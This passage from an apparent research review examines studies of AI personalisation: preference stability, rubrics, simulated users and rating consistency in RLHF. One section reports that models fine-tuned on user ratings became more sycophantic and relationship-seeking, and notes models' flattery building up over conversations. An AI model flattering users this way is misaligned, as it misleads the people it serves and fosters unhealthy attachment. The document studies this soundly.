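People stood by a statement for two years yet didn't keep the same favourite for two minutes, but the percentages measure different things and can both be right. Suppose a participant's statement asks for honest and polite answers, and all four models reply honestly and politely. Each reply then earns the same credit, like the two jargon-free replies in the first example, so her choice depends on something the statement doesn't mention. She can hold the principle for years and have no firm favourite among these four models. The gap is evidence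 that such statements leave many choices open, but not that they are false.

Participants' behaviour matched their stated preferences even less closely. Kirk and colleagues recorded which model each participant wrote to first after seeing the opening replies, how many messages each model received, and how much the participant typed. These measures pointed to the same favourite as the rankings, ratings and bids in only about 30 to 39 per cent of cases, not far above the 25 per cent expected by chance. Ratings and bids agreed with each other 72.3 per cent of the time, although the payments were hypothetical.

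Kirk and colleagues take this as a reason not to rely only on what people report. But the behavioural measures may be weaker here. Participants had to try all four models and sent each only about three messages, and someone might write more to a model because it had misunderstood her. Either way, an assistant that inferred preferences from how much a user types would usually misidentify her favourite model.

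### Why the prompted models did worse

| | Share of favourite opening replies | Odds of choosing its opening reply, relative to generic | Odds of ranking it first, relative to generic | Rating relative to generic (0–100 scale) | Average opening reply, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | 1.46 | 1.70 | +5.8 | 355 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.31 | 1.60 | +4.3 | 355 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 306 |
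| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | 0.80 | −3.6 | 262 |

Giving a model information about its user made people like its replies less. They chose the prompted model's reply about 80 times for every 100 times they chose the generic model's (an odds ratio of 0.80).

Most of the penalty seems to come from length. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of choosing an opening reply by 1.57, and the prompted models wrote the shortest replies. Once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, these models' disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant.

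The adjustment doesn't explain why the replies were short. If someone's text profile includes a preference for concise answers, a model that follows it will write less, but that person may still pick the longer reply when she sees both. Brevity is one of six dimensions that Kirk and colleagues identified in the written statements. Analysing the participants who asked for short answers separately would show whether the prompted models were failing them or doing what they had asked.

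In any case, the result does not test the written statements on their own. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four prompted models. Half of the models received only demographic details such as age, gender and employment status. The other half also received a text profile written by GPT-4o, which drew on the statement and other information.

It is also unclear whether the text profiles helped. Kirk and colleagues describe the differences between the four versions as minimal, and in their regression, ratings were only 0.9 points lower with demographics alone, which could easily be chance. But a footnote gives average ratings of 52 with demographics and 59 with the profile, which are hard to reconcile with the regression. In the regression, the 70-billion-parameter model also scored six points below the smaller one, which is surprising for a more capable model.

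To test the statements alone, researchers could give the same model no information, the person's own statement or a stranger's statement, and keep the replies the same length. They should also use a newer model. Kirk and colleagues didn't optimise their prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with the most capable systems.

### What the learned numbers added

The individual and pooled models both clearly beat the generic one. Because the pooled model treated everyone alike, the gain from learning about each person separately is the difference between the individual and pooled models, which was small. Participants rated the individual model 1.46 points out of 100 higher than the pooled model and bid ten cents more a week for it. In head-to-head rankings, the individual model beat the pooled model 51 per cent of the time, which is not distinguishable from a tie.

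Even the 1.46-point gap in ratings depends on how the analysis treats technical failures. About 6.7 per cent of conversations contained an error message instead of a reply, often because no processor was free, and the pooled model had more of these errors than the others. The main analysis adjusts for them. When Kirk and colleagues left out every trial with an error, the gap shrank to about 0.7 points, and when they left out every affected participant, it shrank to 0.4. The gap in opening choices was more robust, with odds ratios of 1.44 and 1.29 after they removed the affected trials.

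Kirk and colleagues suggest that the gain may be so small because most people share many preferences, and because the pooled model may already have adapted to individuals indirectly, since people with similar tastes raise similar subjects. Having only about 46 ratings per person may also have limited what the model could learn. Or the embeddings may have described people well in 2023 and then gone out of date. Comparing the two models soon after training would have helped to distinguish this last possibility from the others.

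Most of the individual model's advantage came from preferences that people share, so its success two years on is little evidence of whether personal preferences are stable. Fine-tuning helped about as much in the conversations about emotional wellbeing as in the subjects covered in 2023, so the shared preferences carried over to a new context, but personal ones may not have.

The study also doesn't show that learned numbers represent people better than readable text does. The individual model had an embedding and a language model retrained on the ratings, while the prompted model had text and no retraining. A fair comparison would start from the pooled model and add an embedding for some participants and a text profile for others. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the embeddings capture preferences people can't put into words, since the individual model kept some of its advantage after they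 adjusted for length. That is possible, but they didn't retrain a model in the same way using a written version of those preferences.

As with PARL's rubrics, swapping embeddings between participants would show how much the numbers capture about each person.

### The rise in sycophancy

Fine-tuning on people's ratings also changed the models in ways few people had asked for. GPT-5.4 scored the replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the others on sycophancy and 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking, which means acting like a friend instead of a tool. They also scored 0.46 points higher on specificity, a more welcome change.

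Participants' ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy, and 1.1 points higher for each extra point of relationship-seeking, with length and the other traits held constant. Multiplying these figures by how much the models changed on each trait suggests that specificity added about two points to the fine-tuned models' ratings and sycophancy about one. This split is only a rough guide because the figures are based on correlations.

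None of the 20 topic clusters in the written statements is about flattery, and several are about honesty. A preference model learned from ratings can therefore pick up something its users would object to if they saw it written down. An embedding has no labelled weight to correct, such as the sycophancy weight in *From Constitutions to Control*, but a developer can still measure sycophancy in the replies.

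A rubric induced from the same ratings might well include "agrees with the user" as a criterion, and a user who read the rubric could delete that criterion. She might then like the replies less in the moment. The study measured only immediate reactions, so it doesn't show whether she would be better off. Kirk and colleagues warn that flattery and emotional attachment may do harm over months of use.

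### Which methods people find acceptable

At the end of the study, participants rated six sources of information that an AI could use to personalise its replies. They scored each from 0 to 100 on how useful it would be, how much control it would leave them, and how comfortable they would feel. Kirk and colleagues call a source active if the person deliberately supplies the information and passive if the system gathers or infers it. Active sources averaged 74.2 and passive ones 52.5. The figures below for each source come from the study's regression.

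| What the AI learns from | Type | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions the person wrote | Active | 76 |
| The person's ratings of replies | Active | 73 |
| Full chat history | Passive | 64 |
| Demographics | Passive | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | Passive | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements | Passive | 36 |

Chat history, which ChatGPT and Gemini now use for memory, scored 71 for usefulness but only 58 for control. People evidently expect it to work but are less sure they could control it.

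Kirk and colleagues point out that the individual model learns from ratings, a method people find acceptable. But the survey asked only about the source of the information, not about whether people could read what the system inferred from it. Someone may be happy for an AI to learn from her ratings and still want to see its conclusions. To test this, the survey would need to ask separately about a readable rubric and a list of numbers, both learned from the same ratings.

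### How far simulated users fell short

Researchers often test personalisation on simulated users, because real ones are slow and expensive to recruit. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Its instructions contained the person's demographics, their written statement and their own description of their values. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models in that person's place. In another, it also took the person's place in the conversations.

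| | Matches the person's top-ranked model | Mean Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| Chance | 25% | 0 |

The simulations did well on averages. Across all trials, the strength of each model estimated from simulated rankings had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the human results, although the version that read real conversations put the pooled model narrowly ahead of the individual one. Simulated users are useful for finding out which model is more popular, but not for checking whether a rubric fits a particular person.

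The experiment is also the closest PRISM-X comes to testing whether written statements predict choices, since GPT-4o was given a person's statement and had to name their favourite. The profile doesn't account for all of the 40.1 per cent, because always naming the individual model would have been right about 31 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o, like the participants, tended to choose long, specific replies. Rerunning the simulation with a stranger's profile would show how much the person's own words contributed.

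Some of the errors came from the order of the models in the input rather than from anything about the person. When GPT-4o held the conversations, it ranked the first model in its input best 44.9 per cent of the time and the last one only 7.2 per cent. Human participants chose each position between 23 and 29 per cent of the time. Random ordering cancels this bias in the averages but not in any single judgement, which is one reason the simulations could be right about the population and wrong about individuals.

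The simulated users also talked differently. They favoured familiar policy debates such as universal basic income, while real participants raised abortion, immigration and recent news. The simulated users flattered the models and repeated details from their profiles almost word for word. Real people's messages averaged 7.3 on a 10-point scale for how natural they sounded, compared with 2.3 for the simulated messages.

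These differences also changed the models' behaviour. In conversations with real people, flattery from one side tended to be followed by more from the other, but when a simulated user became more flattering, the model became less so. A test with simulated users could therefore miss flattery that builds up over a conversation with a real person.

Real people also varied more from one topic to another than their simulated versions did. In a test of stability across contexts, a simulated user who keeps restating her profile will make a rubric based on that profile look more stable than it is. Kirk and colleagues note that newer simulators are considerably more advanced than GPT-4o with a written persona. But a new simulator would need to match individual people's choices, and how those choices vary between tasks, before it could replace real people in such a test.

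## Repeated choices: which preferences stay the same

In PRISM-X, people stood by general statements they had written nearly two years earlier, but they did not judge the same replies again. Asking someone to make the same choice twice tests more directly whether their preferences are stable over time. It also provides a benchmark for models that predict that person's choices.

### The same choices five months later

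*DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI agent that answers questions by reading scientific papers and writing a report. Over five weeks, 19 computer science researchers chose from a list of questions that other people had asked a similar system. For each question, a language model proposed eight actions the agent could take, such as "Add a section on datasets". The researcher ticked the actions they wanted, then read a report that followed their choices.

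Five months later, 18 of the researchers went back to four of their questions each and chose again. Simply counting how often the two sets of choices match would be misleading, because people accept about two-thirds of the actions. Someone who ticked every box the second time would match her earlier choices two-thirds of the time without having read anything. Balepur and colleagues therefore used F1, which they calculated separately for "selected" and "rejected":

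F1 = 2 × (actions with that answer both times) / (actions with it the first time + actions with it the second time)

They then averaged the two values, so rejections count as much as selections. Suppose a user chooses among 32 actions, eight for each of four questions:

| | Selected the second time | Rejected the second time |
|---|---|---|
| **Selected the first time** | 18 | 4 |
| **Rejected the first time** | 5 | 5 |

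F1 is 36/45, or 0.80, for selected actions and 10/19, or 0.53, for rejected ones, for an average of 0.66. If she had ticked everything the second time, the two values would be 0.81 and 0, with an average of 0.41. Random choices score about 0.5.

The researchers' agreement with their own original choices was 0.672, close to that of the invented user, who changed her mind about nine of the 32 actions. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, predicted a researcher's original choices almost as well (0.664) when given that researcher's other choices from the study.

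Individual self-agreement scores ranged from 0.434, no better than guessing, to 0.945. With about 32 choices per person, the scores would have varied a good deal by chance even if everyone had been equally consistent. People probably do differ in consistency, but by less than this range suggests.

### Why self-agreement is not an upper limit

Although the averages were similar, GPT-5 predicted the least consistent people's choices better than their own second answers did, but it did much worse than the second answers of some of the most consistent people. Those consistent people's choices were evidently predictable, so a better model of their preferences could still improve on GPT-5's results.

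A model's accuracy can also exceed the rate at which a user agrees with herself. Suppose a user would select an action 80 per cent of the time, depending on her mood. Two of her answers will agree only 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), because either one may be the exception. A model that always predicts "selected" will be right 80 per cent of the time. Self-agreement is a useful benchmark, but a rubric score above it isn't necessarily suspicious.

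The comparison also favoured GPT-5. Its examples and the choices it predicted came from the same five weeks, while the people had to reproduce their choices after five months. They may have answered some questions differently because their preferences had changed, which wouldn't mean their original choices were hard to predict. Repeating some questions after a week as well would have separated these changes from inconsistency.

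### Definitions for other readers

The reasons people gave for their choices help explain some of the changes. One person selected "Start with concise definitions of fall detection" the first time because it was "perfect for their audience". Five months later, they rejected it because they "already know what a fall is". They were thinking of sharing the report the first time and of reading it themselves the second time.

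A rubric with the criterion "starts with definitions" would correctly predict only one of these two choices. Adding the scope condition "in reports for other people" makes it predict both, but two choices are too few to establish that condition.

The agent could not determine which situation applied because neither the question nor the proposed action mentioned a reader. People recorded a purpose for each question, such as learning or writing, but giving GPT-5 that purpose and the person's expertise did not improve its predictions. None of the listed purposes indicated who would read the report.

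Another person no longer wanted a new interpretation of hallucinations because they were now "interested in solutions, not new insights". Their goal for that report had changed, but they may still want new insights from other reports. Such shifts may be unusually common in this study because people were working on other people's questions, so they had to imagine a purpose for each report.

### Written rules against past choices

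Balepur and colleagues also asked each person to write five rules describing their ideal research system, which is close to writing a preference rubric. They then tested how well GPT-5 could predict people's choices from these rules and from other information.

| What GPT-5 had | F1 |
|---|---|
| Five rules the person wrote | 0.603 |
| Choices from all users | 0.614 |
| Five rules GPT-5 inferred from the person's choices | 0.631 |
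| 50 of the person's choices, picked at random | 0.641 |
| All the person's earlier choices | 0.683 |

Each score has a standard error of about 0.02, so the small differences could be due to chance. But the person's full history clearly did better than the rules they had written, which were no more useful than knowing what everyone else had chosen. Five rules can't contain as much information as several hundred choices, but the inferred rules had the same limit and did at least as well.

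In a follow-up, 18 people asked ten new questions each, and GPT-4.1 proposed actions based on different information about each person. People selected 85.7 per cent of the actions based on their past choices, 81.7 per cent of those based on the question alone, and 74.1 per cent of those based on their own rules. Using the rules made the suggestions worse than giving the model no information about the user, possibly because the model applied them to questions they were never meant for. Users who write their own rubrics have good reason to check them against their choices before relying on them.

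### Three people over several days

Stability may also depend on the kind of preference. The first study in *Elicitive User Interfaces* found little sign that its 12 participants reused particular interface designs. They were more consistent about how they wanted the system to ask for their input. Their willingness to be asked in the first two sessions had a rank correlation of 0.69 with their willingness in the third.

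Three of them then used the system for their own tasks over three to four days. Two completed six sessions and one completed seven. The researchers estimated six settings for each person, including how many questions the system should ask at once, how noticeable the questions should be, and how finished the interface should look while the system was asking them.

Several settings did not change after the second session for any of the three people. The setting for how finished the interface should look changed later for two of them, in the fifth session for one and the seventh for the other. Their comments suggest another missing scope condition, because whether they wanted to respond to a rough sketch depended on what it showed.

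The researchers also used each person's first three sessions to predict whether they would respond to the system's questions in later sessions. They compared these predictions with ones based on everyone's history, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a response, 0 for none). Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50 per cent scores 0.25.

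| | Own history | Pooled history |
|---|---|---|
| Participant 2 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Participant 8 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Participant 3 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Using personal history slightly improved predictions for two people and made them worse for the third. For participants 2 and 3, these predictions were no better than always predicting 50 per cent. Personal history was more useful for predicting how people felt about being asked. Participant 2 was glad about every later question, which matched the prediction based on her own history, while the prediction based on the pooled history was less positive. A system that counted only responses would classify someone who wants to be asked but often doesn't answer as uninterested.

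Three people can show that a pattern is possible, but not how common it is. Even if only half of all users settled this early, all three people in a sample would do so one time in eight. The method may also have made the settings look more stable than they were. Each estimate included all the earlier sessions, so each new session could change it less. From the fourth session, the system also used the profile to decide what to ask, which limited people's chances to contradict it. The sessions all took place within a few days, so the study didn't test whether the settings would last for months.

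All three participants wanted one profile they could adjust for a task, rather than a separate profile for each task. In a rubric, this would mean general criteria with a few scope conditions.

### Ratings that express no preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings express no preference at all, whereas the studies discussed so far assume that people have preferences, even if these change. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training assistants on people's judgements of their replies. Developers who combine these judgements, or fit a model to one person's, assume that the judgements express preferences.

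Ghafouri and colleagues take the idea of a non-attitude from survey research. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant. They cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who asked people about political issues more than once and found that their answers on several issues were only weakly related from one time to the next. Later surveys that offered "I don't know" as an option got very different distributions of answers.

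A constructed preference is one that a person forms only when asked. It contains some information, because the considerations behind it may matter to her, but different considerations may come to mind on another occasion. For example, people choose differently when they read about a 90 per cent survival rate than when they read about a 10 per cent death rate.

The difference affects what a system should do with an inconsistent answer. Non-attitudes give the system nothing to learn, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding ratings that reflect them or giving those ratings less weight. For constructed preferences, they recommend asking better questions and interpreting the answers cautiously.

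### Four tests of consistency

They propose four tests, each of which repeats a question in some form and checks whether the answers agree.

| Test | What the researcher does | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Asks the same question on another occasion | A non-attitude |
| Wording | Rephrases the question without changing its meaning | A constructed preference |
| Order | Shows the same two replies in the opposite order | Careless answering, or a pull towards whichever reply comes first |
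| Related items | Asks about different cases that involve the same value | No coherent position, or a real one that is still unsettled |

The score for the first three tests is the share of repeated questions that get the same answer. On a scale from 0 to 100, answers within about 15 points of each other can count as the same. With only two options, guessing would produce a share near one half.

None of these tests can identify a person who consistently reads a word in an unusual sense. Suppose most raters take "helpful" to mean "informative", and one takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". She will choose the supportive reply again next month, when the order of the replies is swapped, and in every related case. Her answers are consistent because they reflect a real preference, but not the one the researcher meant to ask about.

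To find users who understand a word differently from most people, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing people about how they understood the question, or checking statistically whether an item works the same way in different groups. For a personal rubric, a researcher could also replace a word such as "helpful" with possible definitions. If the user's choices stay the same when "helpful" becomes "supportive" but change when it becomes "informative", the rubric should say "supportive". Otherwise, a judge using the usual meaning of "helpful" will misapply a criterion that the user holds consistently.

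### Measuring inconsistency in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot replies from 2023. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer different requests, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used embeddings to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent) were inconsistent.

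They also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56 per cent of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger pool of pairs, matched only by the user's message. PRISM showed people several models' replies to the same message, so many of those pairs may contain different replies that deserved different scores.

A stricter check kept only the 44 cases in which a person had rated the same reply by the same model to the same message and given scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers read each case and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes in doing the task, and one as a real but unsettled preference. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54; the answer could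 seem either balanced or evasive.

These cases show that the same person can give the same text very different scores. The classification is less certain, because it depends on whether the researchers think anyone could have a preference about such a text. The rater may also have had a good reason to change the score. If they were comparing replies, a greeting could deserve 100 beside three poor replies from other models and 50 beside three better ones.

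PluriHarms tested the effect of wording with three pairs of requests that a single researcher had judged equivalent. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But one pair asked about the degrees of a bank's senior executives and then about its chief executive's education, which isn't really the same question.

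### What filtering removes

To see whether inconsistency affects group decisions, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms rater a score for every harm theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected for the same number of her ratings picked at random

A value well below 1 means she gives similar ratings to requests within a theme. A value near 1 means her ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated requests.

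The paper reports that filtering out the raters with high scores flipped the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of requests, and moved the mean rating by 13.2 points. Both figures need qualifying. In the paper's analysis, 13.2 points is the gap between the mean ratings of the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If the halves gave similar numbers of ratings, removing one would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

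According to an appendix, 17 verdicts flipped when only the more consistent raters were kept, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent raters were kept. The appendix does not show how these counts produce 18.6 per cent. The simulation also drew only five raters at a time, so some verdicts would flip whichever half of the raters was removed. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would have shown how many verdicts flip by chance.

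A more basic objection is that filtering may discard people whose preferences depend on context. The inconsistency score compares ratings of different requests, not repeated ratings of the same one. Someone who judges each case separately, and considers a general question about privacy harmless but a request for a stranger's address dangerous, will therefore have a high score, while someone who gives every privacy question 90 will have a low one. The more consistent raters also gave higher harm ratings on average (a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and harm), so the filter may favour people who rate whole themes as harmful over people who make distinctions.

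Ghafouri and colleagues answer a version of this objection. They accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75 per cent of contexts can have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They only insist on separating such cases from non-attitudes and from answers that vary with irrelevant details such as wording or order.

This is a good answer in principle, but their filter doesn't make the separation. Another of their results also counts against removing raters entirely. In their statistical model, inconsistency varied more between themes than between raters, and traits such as age, education and politics explained almost none of it. A rater who is inconsistent on one theme may be quite consistent on another, so it would make more sense to discount each person's ratings theme by theme. Their study also leaves open whether filtering would improve models trained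 on the remaining ratings.

### Testing one criterion

The same tests can show why a single criterion seems to fit its user only half the time. Suppose three users, Ada, Bea and Cara, all have the criterion "gives the recommendation before the reasons" in their rubrics. A researcher shows them 20 pairs of emails and 20 pairs of reports, where the two texts in each pair differ only in whether the recommendation comes first. The users choose from every pair in March and again in September. They also repeat the March choices a week later, then with both texts paraphrased, and then with their order reversed. The figures are invented.

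| | Ada | Bea | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose recommendation first: emails, March | 55% | 90% | 95% |
| Reports, March | 50% | 85% | 10% |
| Emails, September | 50% | 15% | 95% |
| Reports, September | 55% | 20% | 10% |
| **Average of these four** | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Same choice a week later | 52.5% | 90% | 92.5% |
| Same choice after paraphrasing | 50% | 87.5% | 90% |
| Same choice with the order swapped | 47.5% | 90% | 92.5% |

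On average, the criterion looks equally useless for all three. A filter like PARL's, with an 80 per cent threshold, would delete it from every rubric, but that would be right only for Ada.

When Ada chooses between the same pairs again after only a week, she makes the same choice about half the time, so no rubric could predict her choices much better than guessing. She may have no preference about the order, and the system should leave it out of her rubric or ask her about something else.

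Bea has changed her mind. In March, her choices stayed the same from week to week and didn't depend on wording or order, but by September she wanted the reasons first in both kinds of text. The researcher should give her the September choices again a week later to check that the new preference is just as steady. If it is, the rubric needs the opposite criterion, and Bea's March choices should no longer count against that criterion.

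Cara's rubric lacks a scope condition. Her choices hardly change over time, but they differ sharply between emails and reports. The original criterion predicts 52.5 per cent of her choices, while "recommendation first in emails, reasons first in reports" predicts 92.5 per cent, which is about as often as she makes the same choice when asked again. The researcher should confirm this result on new emails and reports.

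To test how far the condition extends, the researcher could give Cara related pairs in which one version puts the conclusion before the data and the other puts it after. If she again wants the conclusion first in emails and last in reports, her preference is probably about how to organise each kind of document. One broader criterion could then replace several narrow ones.

With only 20 pairs, a result near 50 per cent can easily be off by 20 points, so Ada's 50 and 55 per cent are indistinguishable. Bea's fall from 90 to 15 per cent is far too large to be chance. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per person, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat so that people don't answer from memory.

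Even steady results can mislead if the user has to imagine part of the situation. Bea might have pictured her manager reading the texts in March and a client reading them in September. The person in *DRACULA* similarly wanted definitions for an audience but later didn't want them for themselves. Bea would then need a scope condition, even though her results look like a change of mind. Ada might be picturing a different reader every time. To rule this out, the researcher should state who will read each email or report, and deliberately vary the reader.
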